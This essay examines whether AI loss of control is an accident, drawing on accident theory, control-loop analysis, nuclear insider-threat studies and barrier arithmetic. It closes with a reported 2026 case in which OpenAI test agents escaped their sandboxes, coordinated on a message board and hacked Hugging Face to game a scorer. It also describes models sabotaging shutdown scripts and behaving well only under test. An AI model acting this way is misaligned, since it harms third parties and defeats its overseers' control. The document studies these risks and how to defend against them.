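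In the same year, Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018) and argued that many AI systems are both complex and tightly coupled. Ordinary commercial software has an estimated 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and machine learning adds networks whose workings nobody can fully inspect. When such a system fails, its operators may not know whether the cause is a faulty sensor, biased training data or an attack. In financial trading, cyberspace and combat, the system may also act too fast for anyone to stop it.

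Maas doesn't think that every AI system is like this. A program that advises judges on sentencing may be badly biased, but courts work slowly enough for people to catch some of its errors. In healthcare and transport, everyone involved has an interest in safety and a reason to share lessons. Neither protection exists on a battlefield, where decisions are fast and an enemy is trying to make the system fail. Maas's argument therefore supports the second premise best for systems that are fast, networked and competing with others.

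Maas's remedies are close to Perrow's. Engineers could make systems less opaque or less tightly coupled, limit their speed and autonomy outside the settings they were built for, and use a variety of designs so that one flaw doesn't bring down everything. Maas calls these ideas largely speculative, but he notes that engineers can reconfigure an AI system more easily than a nuclear plant. He also cautions that for some AI systems it may be unclear what a near-miss would look like, so people may get few warnings to learn from before a serious failure.

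*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes three ways AI can fail. In a failure of robustness, the system malfunctions because it encounters something unusual. In one invented example, driverless taxis brake sharply beside city buses because they mistake a singer's face on an advertisement for a pedestrian. In a failure of assurance, people can't adequately monitor or control the system. In another invented example, dispatchers watch a program send ambulances from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens, and do nothing because its strange decisions have always turned out well before.

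The third type is a failure of specification, in which the system works towards something subtly different from what people intended. In a hypothetical example, managers at a chip factory tell their software to minimise unplanned stoppages on the packaging line. The software overheats and destroys six machines worth over $100 million each. This leaves no chips to package, so the line never starts and has no unplanned stoppages.

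The factory's software is misaligned, so Arnold and Toner's category of accidents includes at least some cases in which a system competently pursues the wrong aim. This helps the argument, because misalignment alone doesn't stop an event from counting as an accident. They also mention that an AI system might actively resist control, possibly as a strategy it learned in training. But their example is an autopilot designed to soften pilots' sudden movements of the controls, which is a much easier engineering problem than resistance that nobody designed.

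Bengio and colleagues list loss of control as a malfunction in both the 2025 and 2026 editions of their report, and they have some reason to. According to Inside Privacy's summary of the later edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, no combination of current methods entirely eliminates failures such as invented facts and bad medical advice, and AI agents leave people less chance to step in before a failure does harm. An unreliable agent with enough autonomy could be very hard to stop, even if it had no unusual aims.

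### One control loop, worked through

Leveson's STAMP model suits the argument particularly well because it treats all accidents as failures of control. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use STPA, a hazard analysis method based on STAMP, to find ways people could lose control of systems that contain AI.

The method has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous states of the system, that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part and how information gets back to the controller. Next they look for unsafe control actions, in which a controller fails to act when it should, acts when it shouldn't, acts at the wrong time, or stops too early or too late. Finally, they work out what could cause each one.

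Barrett's group applied this to a hypothetical intelligence agency that has legal access to the chat groups of suspected terrorists. An AI agent reads the chats and alerts human intelligence officers when somebody seems to be planning a bombing. The loss to prevent is a bomb going off in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified plot.

Human overseers control the system. They check samples of the chats that the agent flagged and of those it didn't, and compare its alerts with what they learn about plots from other sources. If they are unhappy with the agent, they can change its instructions, retrain it, add terms that should always trigger an alert, or take it out of service. Their unsafe actions would include leaving a bad agent in place, updating a good one unnecessarily, acting too late, and putting an agent back to work because they wrongly believed it was safe. Barrett and colleagues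 found possible causes in every part of the loop, including these:

| Part of the loop | In the example | How the overseers could lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The human overseers | They miscalculate the agent's error rate and make the wrong correction |
| Actuator | The means of changing the agent | Testing and approval take so long that plotters have changed their code words |
| Controlled process | The agent and the officers it alerts | The agent learned in training to value privacy highly, so it doesn't flag chats that would identify people |
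| Sensor | The samples and other feedback | The agent can predict which chats the overseers will sample, and follows their instructions only in those |

The first two causes could affect almost any computer system in a large bureaucracy, but the other two involve misalignment. The method is much the same for all four and consists of finding out what the overseers wrongly believe and why nothing corrected them. The overseers could respond to the last cause without understanding the agent's aims, for instance by keeping their sampling method secret from the agent.

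The group also considers an agent that understands the task better than its overseers do. Suppose the overseers tell it to flag every chat containing a certain term. The agent learns that this would overwhelm the officers with false alarms, so it stops flagging the term. The overseers mistake this for a fault and force the agent to comply, which makes the officers more likely to miss a real plot. An analyst who considered only obedience would probably count this as a success because the overseers regained control of the agent, even though they lost some control of the hazard.

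Barrett's group acknowledges that it studied only one simple loop, with human controllers and a system already in use, and left out groups of AI agents and systems that modify themselves. The method can identify an agent's aims as a cause of trouble, but it doesn't show developers how to give the agent better ones, and the group says it has not tried to address alignment. No one can yet have evidence about how well the method would work on AGI.

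The group defends using STPA on AI by comparing AI to large organisations, which analysts have already studied with the method. In these organisations, a chief executive controls thousands of people who together know far more than any one person and who may deceive their superiors. The group concedes that AI may differ in its speed and in how widely it could deceive people. It adds that the method could still be useful if a future system turned out to be uncontrollable, because analysts who tried and failed to draw a control structure for it would have a good reason not to build it.

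Using an imaginary case, the method's own advocates showed that an accident analysis can describe a deceptive AI system without treating it as just another broken part. Such a case can't show that the method prevents accidents.

The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, which shares its title with a book by Leveson, applies the same approach to the people above the operators. Its author modelled loss-of-control risks at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024, starting from one of Leveson's diagrams. At every level, from company leaders to regulators, courts and the public, people can lose the information or the means they need to act. For example, false logs could mislead a company about what its agents are doing, and lobbying could mislead a regulator.

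The author thinks AI is special because it can "act back" on any of these levels, so one failure of oversight makes the next more likely. On this view, loss of control is usually a series of failures rather than a single event. That gives people more chances to intervene, though each may be harder to take than the last.

### Reports, warnings and emergency plans

If loss of control is an accident risk, governments can base some of their responses on how they handle other accidents. Arnold and Toner propose a shared record of AI accidents and near-misses, like the one American investigators keep for aviation. Companies may not want to publicise their failures, so the government could keep commercial details confidential or make some reports compulsory. Arnold and Toner also suggest a national facility for testing AI systems under stress, and think accident prevention could be a subject for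 talks with China, which faces the same risks.

Much of this is still only a plan. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes inconsistent definitions of an AI incident, late detection and a response capacity that "exists on paper only". It also says that nobody has systematically applied the lessons of other sectors. The third premise is therefore mostly a prediction about AI, however well the same measures have worked for aircraft.

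Intelligence agencies prepare for threats by agreeing in advance on the warning signs and then watching for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrow this method in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They chose seven signs of possible loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, the pursuit of goals that only seemed right in training, and a gradual drift away from safe behaviour.

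They then defined six warning levels. At level 0, nobody has observed the signs. At level 1, researchers have seen them only in experiments, and at level 2 there may be isolated incidents in real use. At level 3, similar incidents are happening in different places. At level 4, there are widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and attempts to restore it are failing. The scheme resembles the British government's terrorism threat levels.

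Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found examples of all seven signs. In one 2025 experiment, researchers at Palisade Research gave an OpenAI model a task and a script that would shut it down partway through. The model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues nonetheless declined to say which level the world had reached, and warned that by level 4, dangerous systems may already be in use on a large scale.

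A scale like this could help officials agree on when to act. But several of the signs involve hiding things, so a system that hid its behaviour well would produce few incidents and get a low reading. The list of signs is also strange for a paper that calls loss of control "an established engineering challenge" and compares it with accidents in aviation and nuclear power, where operators don't have to check whether the machinery is scheming.

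Emergency planning deals with what to do after a warning. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) divide this work into detection, escalation and containment. They found no agreement on which abilities could lead to loss of control, and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition, that developers rehearse their procedures, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers.

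Containment is the hardest part of the plan. Somani and colleagues think firewalls and other ordinary security measures are essential but may not be enough, and containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They therefore call for more research on containment and alignment, alongside the drills and hotlines. A plan for loss of control seems to need some technical work that other emergencies don't, even if it is modelled on them.

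The accident label also helps reach people who doubt that AI will ever become far more capable than humans. Tkeshelashvili's group found that people in AI policy often see loss of control as close to science fiction. Its two crisis exercises suggested that many policymakers had little idea what a loss of control would involve. An official who would dismiss a warning about superintelligence may still take an interest in a system that ignores its shutdown command.

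Legislators have taken some interest in loss of control. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists a California law, the EU's Code of Practice and a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal among the texts that mention it. The senators' definition includes a system that breaks its instructions, operates beyond its intended scope or subverts attempts to shut it down, none of which requires superintelligence. Scholars who doubt the idea of superintelligence discuss these problems too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* dismisses superintelligence, as usually conceived, as incoherent, but it analyses both accidents and misalignment.

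None of this shows that remedies borrowed from other fields will work for AI, and the literature that borrows most heavily doesn't quite show it either. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, including some on safety regulation. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies do much of the research, and that software is harder to detect than a weapons programme.

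Hatz replies that most uses of the nuclear comparison don't depend on a close similarity. It gives scholars concepts for describing rivalry between states and examples of failed policies to avoid, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Even finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives the third premise little support. Moving a safety measure from one technology to another does require the two to be alike in the ways that made the measure work, as Hatz accepts for direct transfer.

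Ding's study of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China bears on Danzig's hope that rivals would help each other avoid accidents. It found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. Rivals could probably exchange reports of simple AI failures without much difficulty, but explaining how to keep an advanced system under control might require them to reveal how it works.

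### Can a foreseen disaster be an accident?

Even the first premise, which looks like the safest of the three, is disputed. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) objects to calling such a disaster an accident. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, which includes human extinction.) Krueger, an AI researcher, thinks the word suggests that nobody could have predicted the effect, when the danger is obvious and developers have failed to take it seriously. He also thinks the word lets developers off too lightly. "A known side-effect is not an accident," he writes. Similarly, if a factory owner pours waste into a river and the fish die, few people would call the deaths accidental, even if the owner didn't mean to kill them.

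Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that people blame each other for accidents all the time. A driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and hits a shop has had an accident, and it is entirely his fault. President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and still found plenty of people to blame. Byrnes wants a word to distinguish an AI system that kills everyone against its developers' wishes from one that does so because they wanted it to. He says newcomers to the subject often assume he means that developers would do this deliberately, even after he has told them many times that he means it would be against their wishes.

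Rob Bensinger, who also writes about AI risk, agreed that the distinction is natural, though he complained that "accident" sounds minor, like breaking a plate. If someone built an AI system to become a dictator and then failed to align it, Bensinger would call the result an accident, because the would-be dictator's wishes made no difference to what happened. He also disliked the alternative term "recklessness", because researchers who heard it would consider whether they felt reckless, find that they didn't, and conclude that the warning was for someone else.

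Much of this disagreement depends on what it means to intend an outcome. Krueger asked Bensinger whether he meant that developers sought an outcome or only that they could have predicted it, and suggested that "unintentional" would usually be a better word. If intending an outcome means seeking it, all three could accept the first premise. But the premise would then rule out only one motive and wouldn't explain why the disaster happened.

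Blame still matters for the choice of theory. If AI developers knew of a serious danger and went ahead anyway, the result would be more like the Challenger disaster, which Perrow did not count as a normal accident, than like Three Mile Island. It would still be an accident in Byrnes's sense, but Maas's theory of normal AI accidents would not be the best explanation of it. In that case, firmer control over the people who decide when to release AI systems would probably help more than making the systems simpler.

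Rohin Shah, another participant in the exchange, thought that Krueger's preferred term, "structural" risk, might spread blame too widely. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas a structural problem can sound like nobody's fault. Krueger granted that this was a good point, but still worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers just need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful. Arnold and Toner had used the 737 MAX to make a similar point about competition. Boeing rushed its development to compete with an Airbus model, and two of the planes crashed, killing hundreds of people.

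## Where the accident comparison breaks down

Remedies for accidents would carry over to AI only if AI systems failed in roughly the way other machines do. Most machines fail independently of their safeguards. A pump is no more likely to seize up on the day its alarm is broken, so a disaster usually takes two unrelated failures at once. An AI system with aims of its own could behave well while its safeguards worked and act on those aims when they didn't.

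An example from nuclear security shows the difference between an accident and a planned act. In the mid-2000s Matthew Bunn, a Harvard scholar of the subject, visited a Russian institute that kept weapons-grade material in a vault. The hallway to the vault had two radiation monitors, one American and one Russian. On Thursdays a neighbouring building made medical isotopes and released enough radiation to set off the American monitor, so the staff switched it off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. As Bunn and Sagan point out in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), every employee knew this, and a thief would have picked a Thursday. If someone had carried material out by mistake on a random working day, the American monitor would have been on four times out of five, but it would always have been off for a planned theft.

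### Three barriers and a million opportunities

Suppose an AI system is behind three barriers, any one of which is enough to prevent a disaster, such as a limit on what it can reach, a program that monitors its actions and a person who approves its important decisions. Each barrier fails one time in 100, independently of the others, so all three fail together one time in a million (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100). The system gets a million opportunities to cause a disaster.

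If the danger is a random fault that occurs once in 1,000 opportunities, a disaster requires the fault to coincide with the triple gap, which happens once in a billion opportunities. The chance of at least one disaster in a million opportunities is then 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 0.1 per cent.

If the fault is replaced by a system that can tell when all three barriers are down and always acts when they are, the chance of disaster at each opportunity rises to one in a million, even though the barriers are as good as before. Over a million opportunities, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent.

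The second figure depends on strong assumptions about the system. It must want something that the barriers prevent, know the state of all three, wait as long as it takes and succeed at the first attempt. Changing the assumptions changes the results a great deal:

| Change to the example | Random fault | System that waits for a gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 63% |
| The system notices only one triple gap in ten | 0.1% | 9.5% |
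| There are 10,000 opportunities instead of a million | 0.001% | 1% |
| There is a fourth independent barrier | 0.001% | 1% |
| A shared cause takes down all three barriers once in 10,000 occasions | 9.6% | Almost 100% |

Adding a fourth barrier, the engineer's usual remedy, helps a lot in both cases, but only if it fails independently of the other three. The shared cause in the last row, which might be a power cut, accounts for only one in 100 of each barrier's failures, yet it makes a disaster from a random fault almost 100 times as likely. A fourth barrier that the same power cut disables would barely reduce that risk.

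Hiding a barrier from an AI system can reduce risk more than adding another barrier. Suppose the system can see the state of two barriers but not the third, and its operators will permanently remove the system the first time they catch it. It acts when both visible barriers are down, but the third catches it 99 times in 100, so the chance of disaster falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. Hiding a barrier would make no difference to a random fault.

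In one respect, the example overstates the protection the barriers provide, because it assumes that the system can't affect them. If the system could switch off just one, the other two would both be down once in 10,000 opportunities, and over a million opportunities a disaster would be almost certain.

None of these numbers is an estimate for any real system, but they show why engineers can learn little about deliberate action from a failure rate measured under random conditions. Bunn (2004) makes the same distinction in a footnote to *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. Safety designers protect against natural hazards and human error, while security designers face "intelligent human beings", who may think of an attack that the designers missed.

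The difference between random and directed trouble also appears in AI research. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an experiment in which Uesato and colleagues trained an AI agent while disturbing its surroundings. When they chose disturbances to make the agent fail, they found failures that random disturbances would almost never have uncovered. An agent could seem robust after extensive random testing and still have a catastrophic weakness.

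### When more guards make things worse

Engineers call a fault that makes every component fail a common-mode error. A person can cause one, as can a power cut. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, whose research on the history of nuclear accidents had already made him suspicious of backups, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could increase the danger.

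Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, explains the reasoning with aircraft engines. A second engine keeps the aircraft flying if the first one stops. But any engine might catch fire and destroy the aircraft even if the others are running well, so each extra engine also adds a little risk. A guard who secretly works for terrorists is like the engine that catches fire, and a site that hires more guards is more likely to hire such a person.

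Sagan described two other ways that extra guards could backfire. Guards may shirk because they expect their colleagues to deal with any trouble, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. With AI, a person who approves a system's decisions may pay less attention after learning that a program also checks them, and a company with several safeguards may give its systems more freedom.

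Bunn agreed that planners shouldn't treat guards like spare parts, but he thought Sagan's figures for shirking were too pessimistic. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards together are 84 per cent effective, five are only 56 per cent effective, and six are useless. Bunn assumed instead that each additional guard cuts everyone's effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level. The total then peaks at about 92 per cent with five guards and declines slowly. No public data showed which curve was right, and Bunn proposed collecting it through exercises with mock attackers.

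Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three of Sagan's problems. Security improved at first as the site hired guards, then fell before reaching the level managers wanted, because their ability to supervise had not grown with the guard force. Managers responded by hiring still more guards, which made infiltration easier. Shirking made this worse. Overconfidence did no harm by itself but left the site more vulnerable to an infiltrator. The simulation assumed that supervision couldn't expand, so it can't show that security would also decline under a careful employer.

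### What a clean record is worth

If a valve opens correctly in 3,000 tests, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, because a valve with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. The inference works if the tests resemble real use, and a valve behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

People behave differently when they know about a test. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee, a security company earned "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance against mock attacks. Its managers had been telling the guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings would be targeted. Bunn and Sagan conclude that a test that staff know about can't truly measure how well a security system works. A surprise attack by armed testers would avoid this problem, but it could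 get someone killed.

An AI system might also behave better when it recognises a test. This possibility came up when METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

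Their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Even so, their reason for agreeing matters more here than the agreement itself. A system may have a clean record because it wouldn't do serious harm or because it couldn't, and the second reason no longer holds once the system becomes capable enough. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also based its reassurance partly on limited capabilities, but for much weaker models. An aircraft carrier's safety record predicts its future safety better because the carrier doesn't become more capable every few months.

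Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It judges severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to be "very unlikely", based on four supporting claims in which it judges other possibilities to be only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

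Several moderately good reasons can together make a strong case, just as three leaky barriers can make a strong defence. But reasons, like barriers, can share a cause of failure. Two of Anthropic's four reasons are its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones, and both could be wrong if models behaved better whenever they recognised a test.

It is hard to tell whether this is happening. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they noticed they were being tested. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores may only mean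 that the models learned in training to game the tests.

If researchers treated every good result as a sign that the system was deceiving them, no evidence could reassure them. They can partly avoid this problem by measuring what a system can do, which is easier than measuring what it would do, but they still have to consider that it might do badly on purpose.

### Near-misses that nobody sees

Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly because people studied near misses. In the worked example, the random fault would occur about 1,000 times in a million opportunities. About 970 of these faults would occur with all three barriers working, and about 29 with one barrier down. The chance of at least one occurring with two barriers down would be roughly one in four. Engineers would probably have about a thousand reports to study without a disaster.

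An AI system that waits for all three barriers to fail would leave no failed attempts to study before the disaster.

Near-misses are hard to interpret even when everyone can see them. Sagan called this difficulty "the catch 22 of close calls", a phrase cited in a Hudson Institute paper. Both sides of the argument over NORAD's false alarms at least knew about the alarms, because a faulty chip can't conceal its failures in the way an AI system might.

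When Bunn and Sagan wrote in 2014, nuclear operators routinely shared reports of safety incidents through international organisations, but had nothing comparable for security. Bunn and Sagan wanted operators to share as much about security incidents as secrecy allowed. AI developers would face a similar problem, because a detailed account of how a system got around its safeguards could help a person, or another system that learned from the account, do the same.

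Human insiders often give themselves away. In one study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, supervisors or colleagues had been worried about 97 per cent of the saboteurs beforehand, and their organisations had ignored the signs. Better reporting might have prevented the sabotage. But the study could include only saboteurs who had been identified, so the careful ones may be missing from the figures.

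An incident can also go unnoticed even when nobody hides it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for cases where its models had broken into real computer systems missed one from months earlier.

Near-miss reporting would still work against a system that waits if it tracked failures in the safeguards instead of the system's behaviour. In the example, each barrier would be down about 10,000 times, and exactly two would be down together about 300 times. Operators could count these gaps whether or not anything had tried to use them, and 300 double failures would be a strong warning that a triple failure was coming.

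But operators can count only the gaps they can see. Bunn and Sagan describe a study of 120 types of tamper-detecting seal. The researchers defeated every type, in about five minutes on average, using materials from a hardware shop and leaving nothing for the usual inspections to find. An operator's records would have shown unbroken seals despite the tampering.

### No second try

Learning from accidents also requires that someone be able to learn afterwards. Strict loss of control, as Apollo Research defines it, is permanent, so nobody could use its lessons to prevent another.

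Defenders of the accident comparison can fairly reply that the lack of a second try is an old problem, since a nuclear war might not allow one either, and that high-reliability organisations already learn mostly from training and small mishaps. On an aircraft carrier, small mishaps are useful because they have much the same causes as large ones. An AI system that waits for its barriers to fail would weaken that connection. Its small errors might be honest mistakes, and its developers could correct them one after another without learning anything about what it would do if all the barriers failed.

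Planning for recovery is harder too. Bunn and Sagan observe that limiting the damage from sabotage at a reactor takes largely the same steps as limiting the damage from an accident. In either case, operators have to restore electric power, keep the fuel under water and limit any release of radioactivity. Theft is different, because the material could be anywhere once it has left the site. An AI system that copied itself beyond its operators' reach would resemble stolen material more than a damaged reactor.

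They also warn operators against assuming that prevention makes recovery plans unnecessary. The accident plan for Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant reportedly described a severe accident as "practically unthinkable", and the plant's operators were badly prepared for the one in 2011. Emergency planning for AI is therefore useful for lesser failures that people could reverse, but it helps less with irreversible ones, which Anthropic's report assesses separately.

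### An accident or an insider?

The strongest reply to this is that security studies already has a literature on purposeful agents inside dangerous systems, which Sagan himself helped write. In a 2017 interview with the Stanford News Service, he called insider threats "ubiquitous" in organisations such as armed services, intelligence agencies and nuclear laboratories. The comparison between AI agents and insiders is becoming fairly literal, since AI companies now use AI agents in their own work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

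Insiders exploit what they know about the safeguards. Robert Hanssen, an analyst at the FBI who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to check whether anyone was investigating him. He also knew which jobs would have required a lie detector test and avoided them. AI developers could follow all of Bunn and Sagan's advice, which is to assume that insiders will study the security measures, to have inventive people look for ways around them, and to watch most closely the staff who know most about them.

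They could also borrow the idea of a design basis threat, which specifies how many attackers a nuclear site must be able to defeat and what those attackers can do. The AI version would assume that the system is uncooperative and specify the capabilities its safeguards must withstand. Developers would have to revise it for each more capable model, whereas the threat to a nuclear site changes slowly.

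An insider also does not have to be malicious. The available evidence suggests that Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He could have killed far more people if he had meant to, but he seems mainly to have wanted to revive interest in the threat of anthrax and in his own work on it. Bunn and Sagan use the case to criticise official definitions of an insider threat that require malice. A misaligned AI system might fit their broader definition quite well, since it could do great harm while pursuing a narrow aim that does not include hurting anyone.

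Other parts of the comparison also fit badly. Employers can look into a person's past, and most sabotage in the computer study followed a dismissal, dispute or other bad experience at work. Bunn and Sagan recommend fair complaints procedures and praise for good work, but it isn't clear what the equivalent measures would be for an AI system.

Nuclear forces also rely on the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to be alone where they could cause a catastrophe. The rule assumes that a traitor's partner will probably be loyal. Conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database, but no expert in a survey that Bunn and Sagan cite thought a group of insiders was a highly credible threat. Copies of one AI model are much more alike than two guards. If training gave one copy an unwanted aim, the copy checking its work would probably have the same aim, and the two would fail together,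 as the barriers did in the power cut.

Leveson's control model supports the accident view in a different way. It can explain accidents in which no component fails, and Barrett's group showed that it can accommodate a deceptive agent. It also doesn't multiply failure rates, so the barrier calculation doesn't count against it. But an analyst would first have to suspect that the agent was deceptive, and would then be doing much the same work as a security planner.

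Most AI failures have involved no scheming. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 incidents in a public database and found some degree of malicious intent in eight. They could see the AI itself as the malicious party in only two, both fairly minor. In one, video game characters used a bug to overpower human players, and in the other, rival Wikipedia bots kept undoing each other's edits. The count dates from 2021, before companies gave AI agents so much freedom, and a frequent type of failure isn't necessarily the most dangerous. Still, a government that prepared only for scheming machines would miss most of the harm that AI does.

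An event can have both ordinary and purposeful causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that year's incidents to a failure of operational security and to two problems with how its models pursued their tasks. The Thursday monitor is similar. Staff turned it off for mundane reasons that an accident investigator would readily understand, but nobody would call a theft through the resulting gap an accident.

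For AI systems that choose when to act, the insider comparison therefore seems to replace the accident description rather than rescue it. The researchers who draw the comparison treat safety and security as different jobs. They complain that many people in nuclear security come from engineering and safety, where they learned to protect against accidents and "not against reactive adversaries", and so place too much trust in measures that worked against the attacks the designers imagined. Security scholars can accept this without leaving their field, which has always included protecting weapons from disloyal guards, but they would have to give up the idea that a good enough safety record settles the matter.

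Many of the methods for managing accident risk would still help if an AI system were looking for gaps in its safeguards, including independent barriers, limits on what the system can reach, and plans for repairing damage. Measures that infer safety from how rarely something has gone wrong would be much less reliable, because the system might be waiting for a chance to act. Those are the measures that aviation and nuclear power have the most experience with.

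## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan, in CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), describe this as the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test and hacking another company. It was an accident in the ordinary sense, because nobody at OpenAI wanted it to happen. But the agents worked towards it for days, and some had written in their reasoning that it was probably not allowed.

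### From the first note to the break-in

The tests measured how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. It had switched off some of the safeguards it gives its public models to see the agents' full abilities. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has released, played a smaller part.

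According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, when an agent in training left a note on a shared server asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. By late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

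On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents that were using the board during one of the tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call saw no need to stop the test. A week later the agents overloaded the server, and it stopped working. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders dealing with the problem had not understood that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered.

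On 8 July, agents set up a new board and got back onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the board, which together sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, running their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloading four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, could read 956 stored secrets there.

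Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but did not know whose system it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's staff discovered what their agents had been doing only after an alert on 19 July. The company told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

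OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that it "should never have occurred". The company paused some of its training and put its largest planned run on hold. It also told staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had applied to the 27 June alert, staff would presumably have had to pause the test, since they had already established that the activity was real.

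### What the company did and what the agents did

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some of these may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to check their methods. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the agents' methods, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

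One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another held back, reasoning that it should not harm real systems, until a different agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, which the hesitant agent treated as permission. A few refused to join, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly took part. Wijk's team found that the agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

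The team spent only six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at one week of activity. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the team's account. METR has since urged AI companies to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results.

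OpenAI's failures are easier to establish. It ran the tests with reduced safeguards, gave agents tasks that may have been impossible without cheating, and let the agents continue after 27 June. It already had monitoring programs that read agents' reasoning and flag misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The instructions and controls in its public chatbot could also make such attacks more than 100 times less likely.

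The agents' conduct is not fully separate from the company's, because OpenAI also trained the agents. OpenAI found that training had sometimes unintentionally rewarded them for getting around their restrictions, which may have encouraged them to do the same in the tests.

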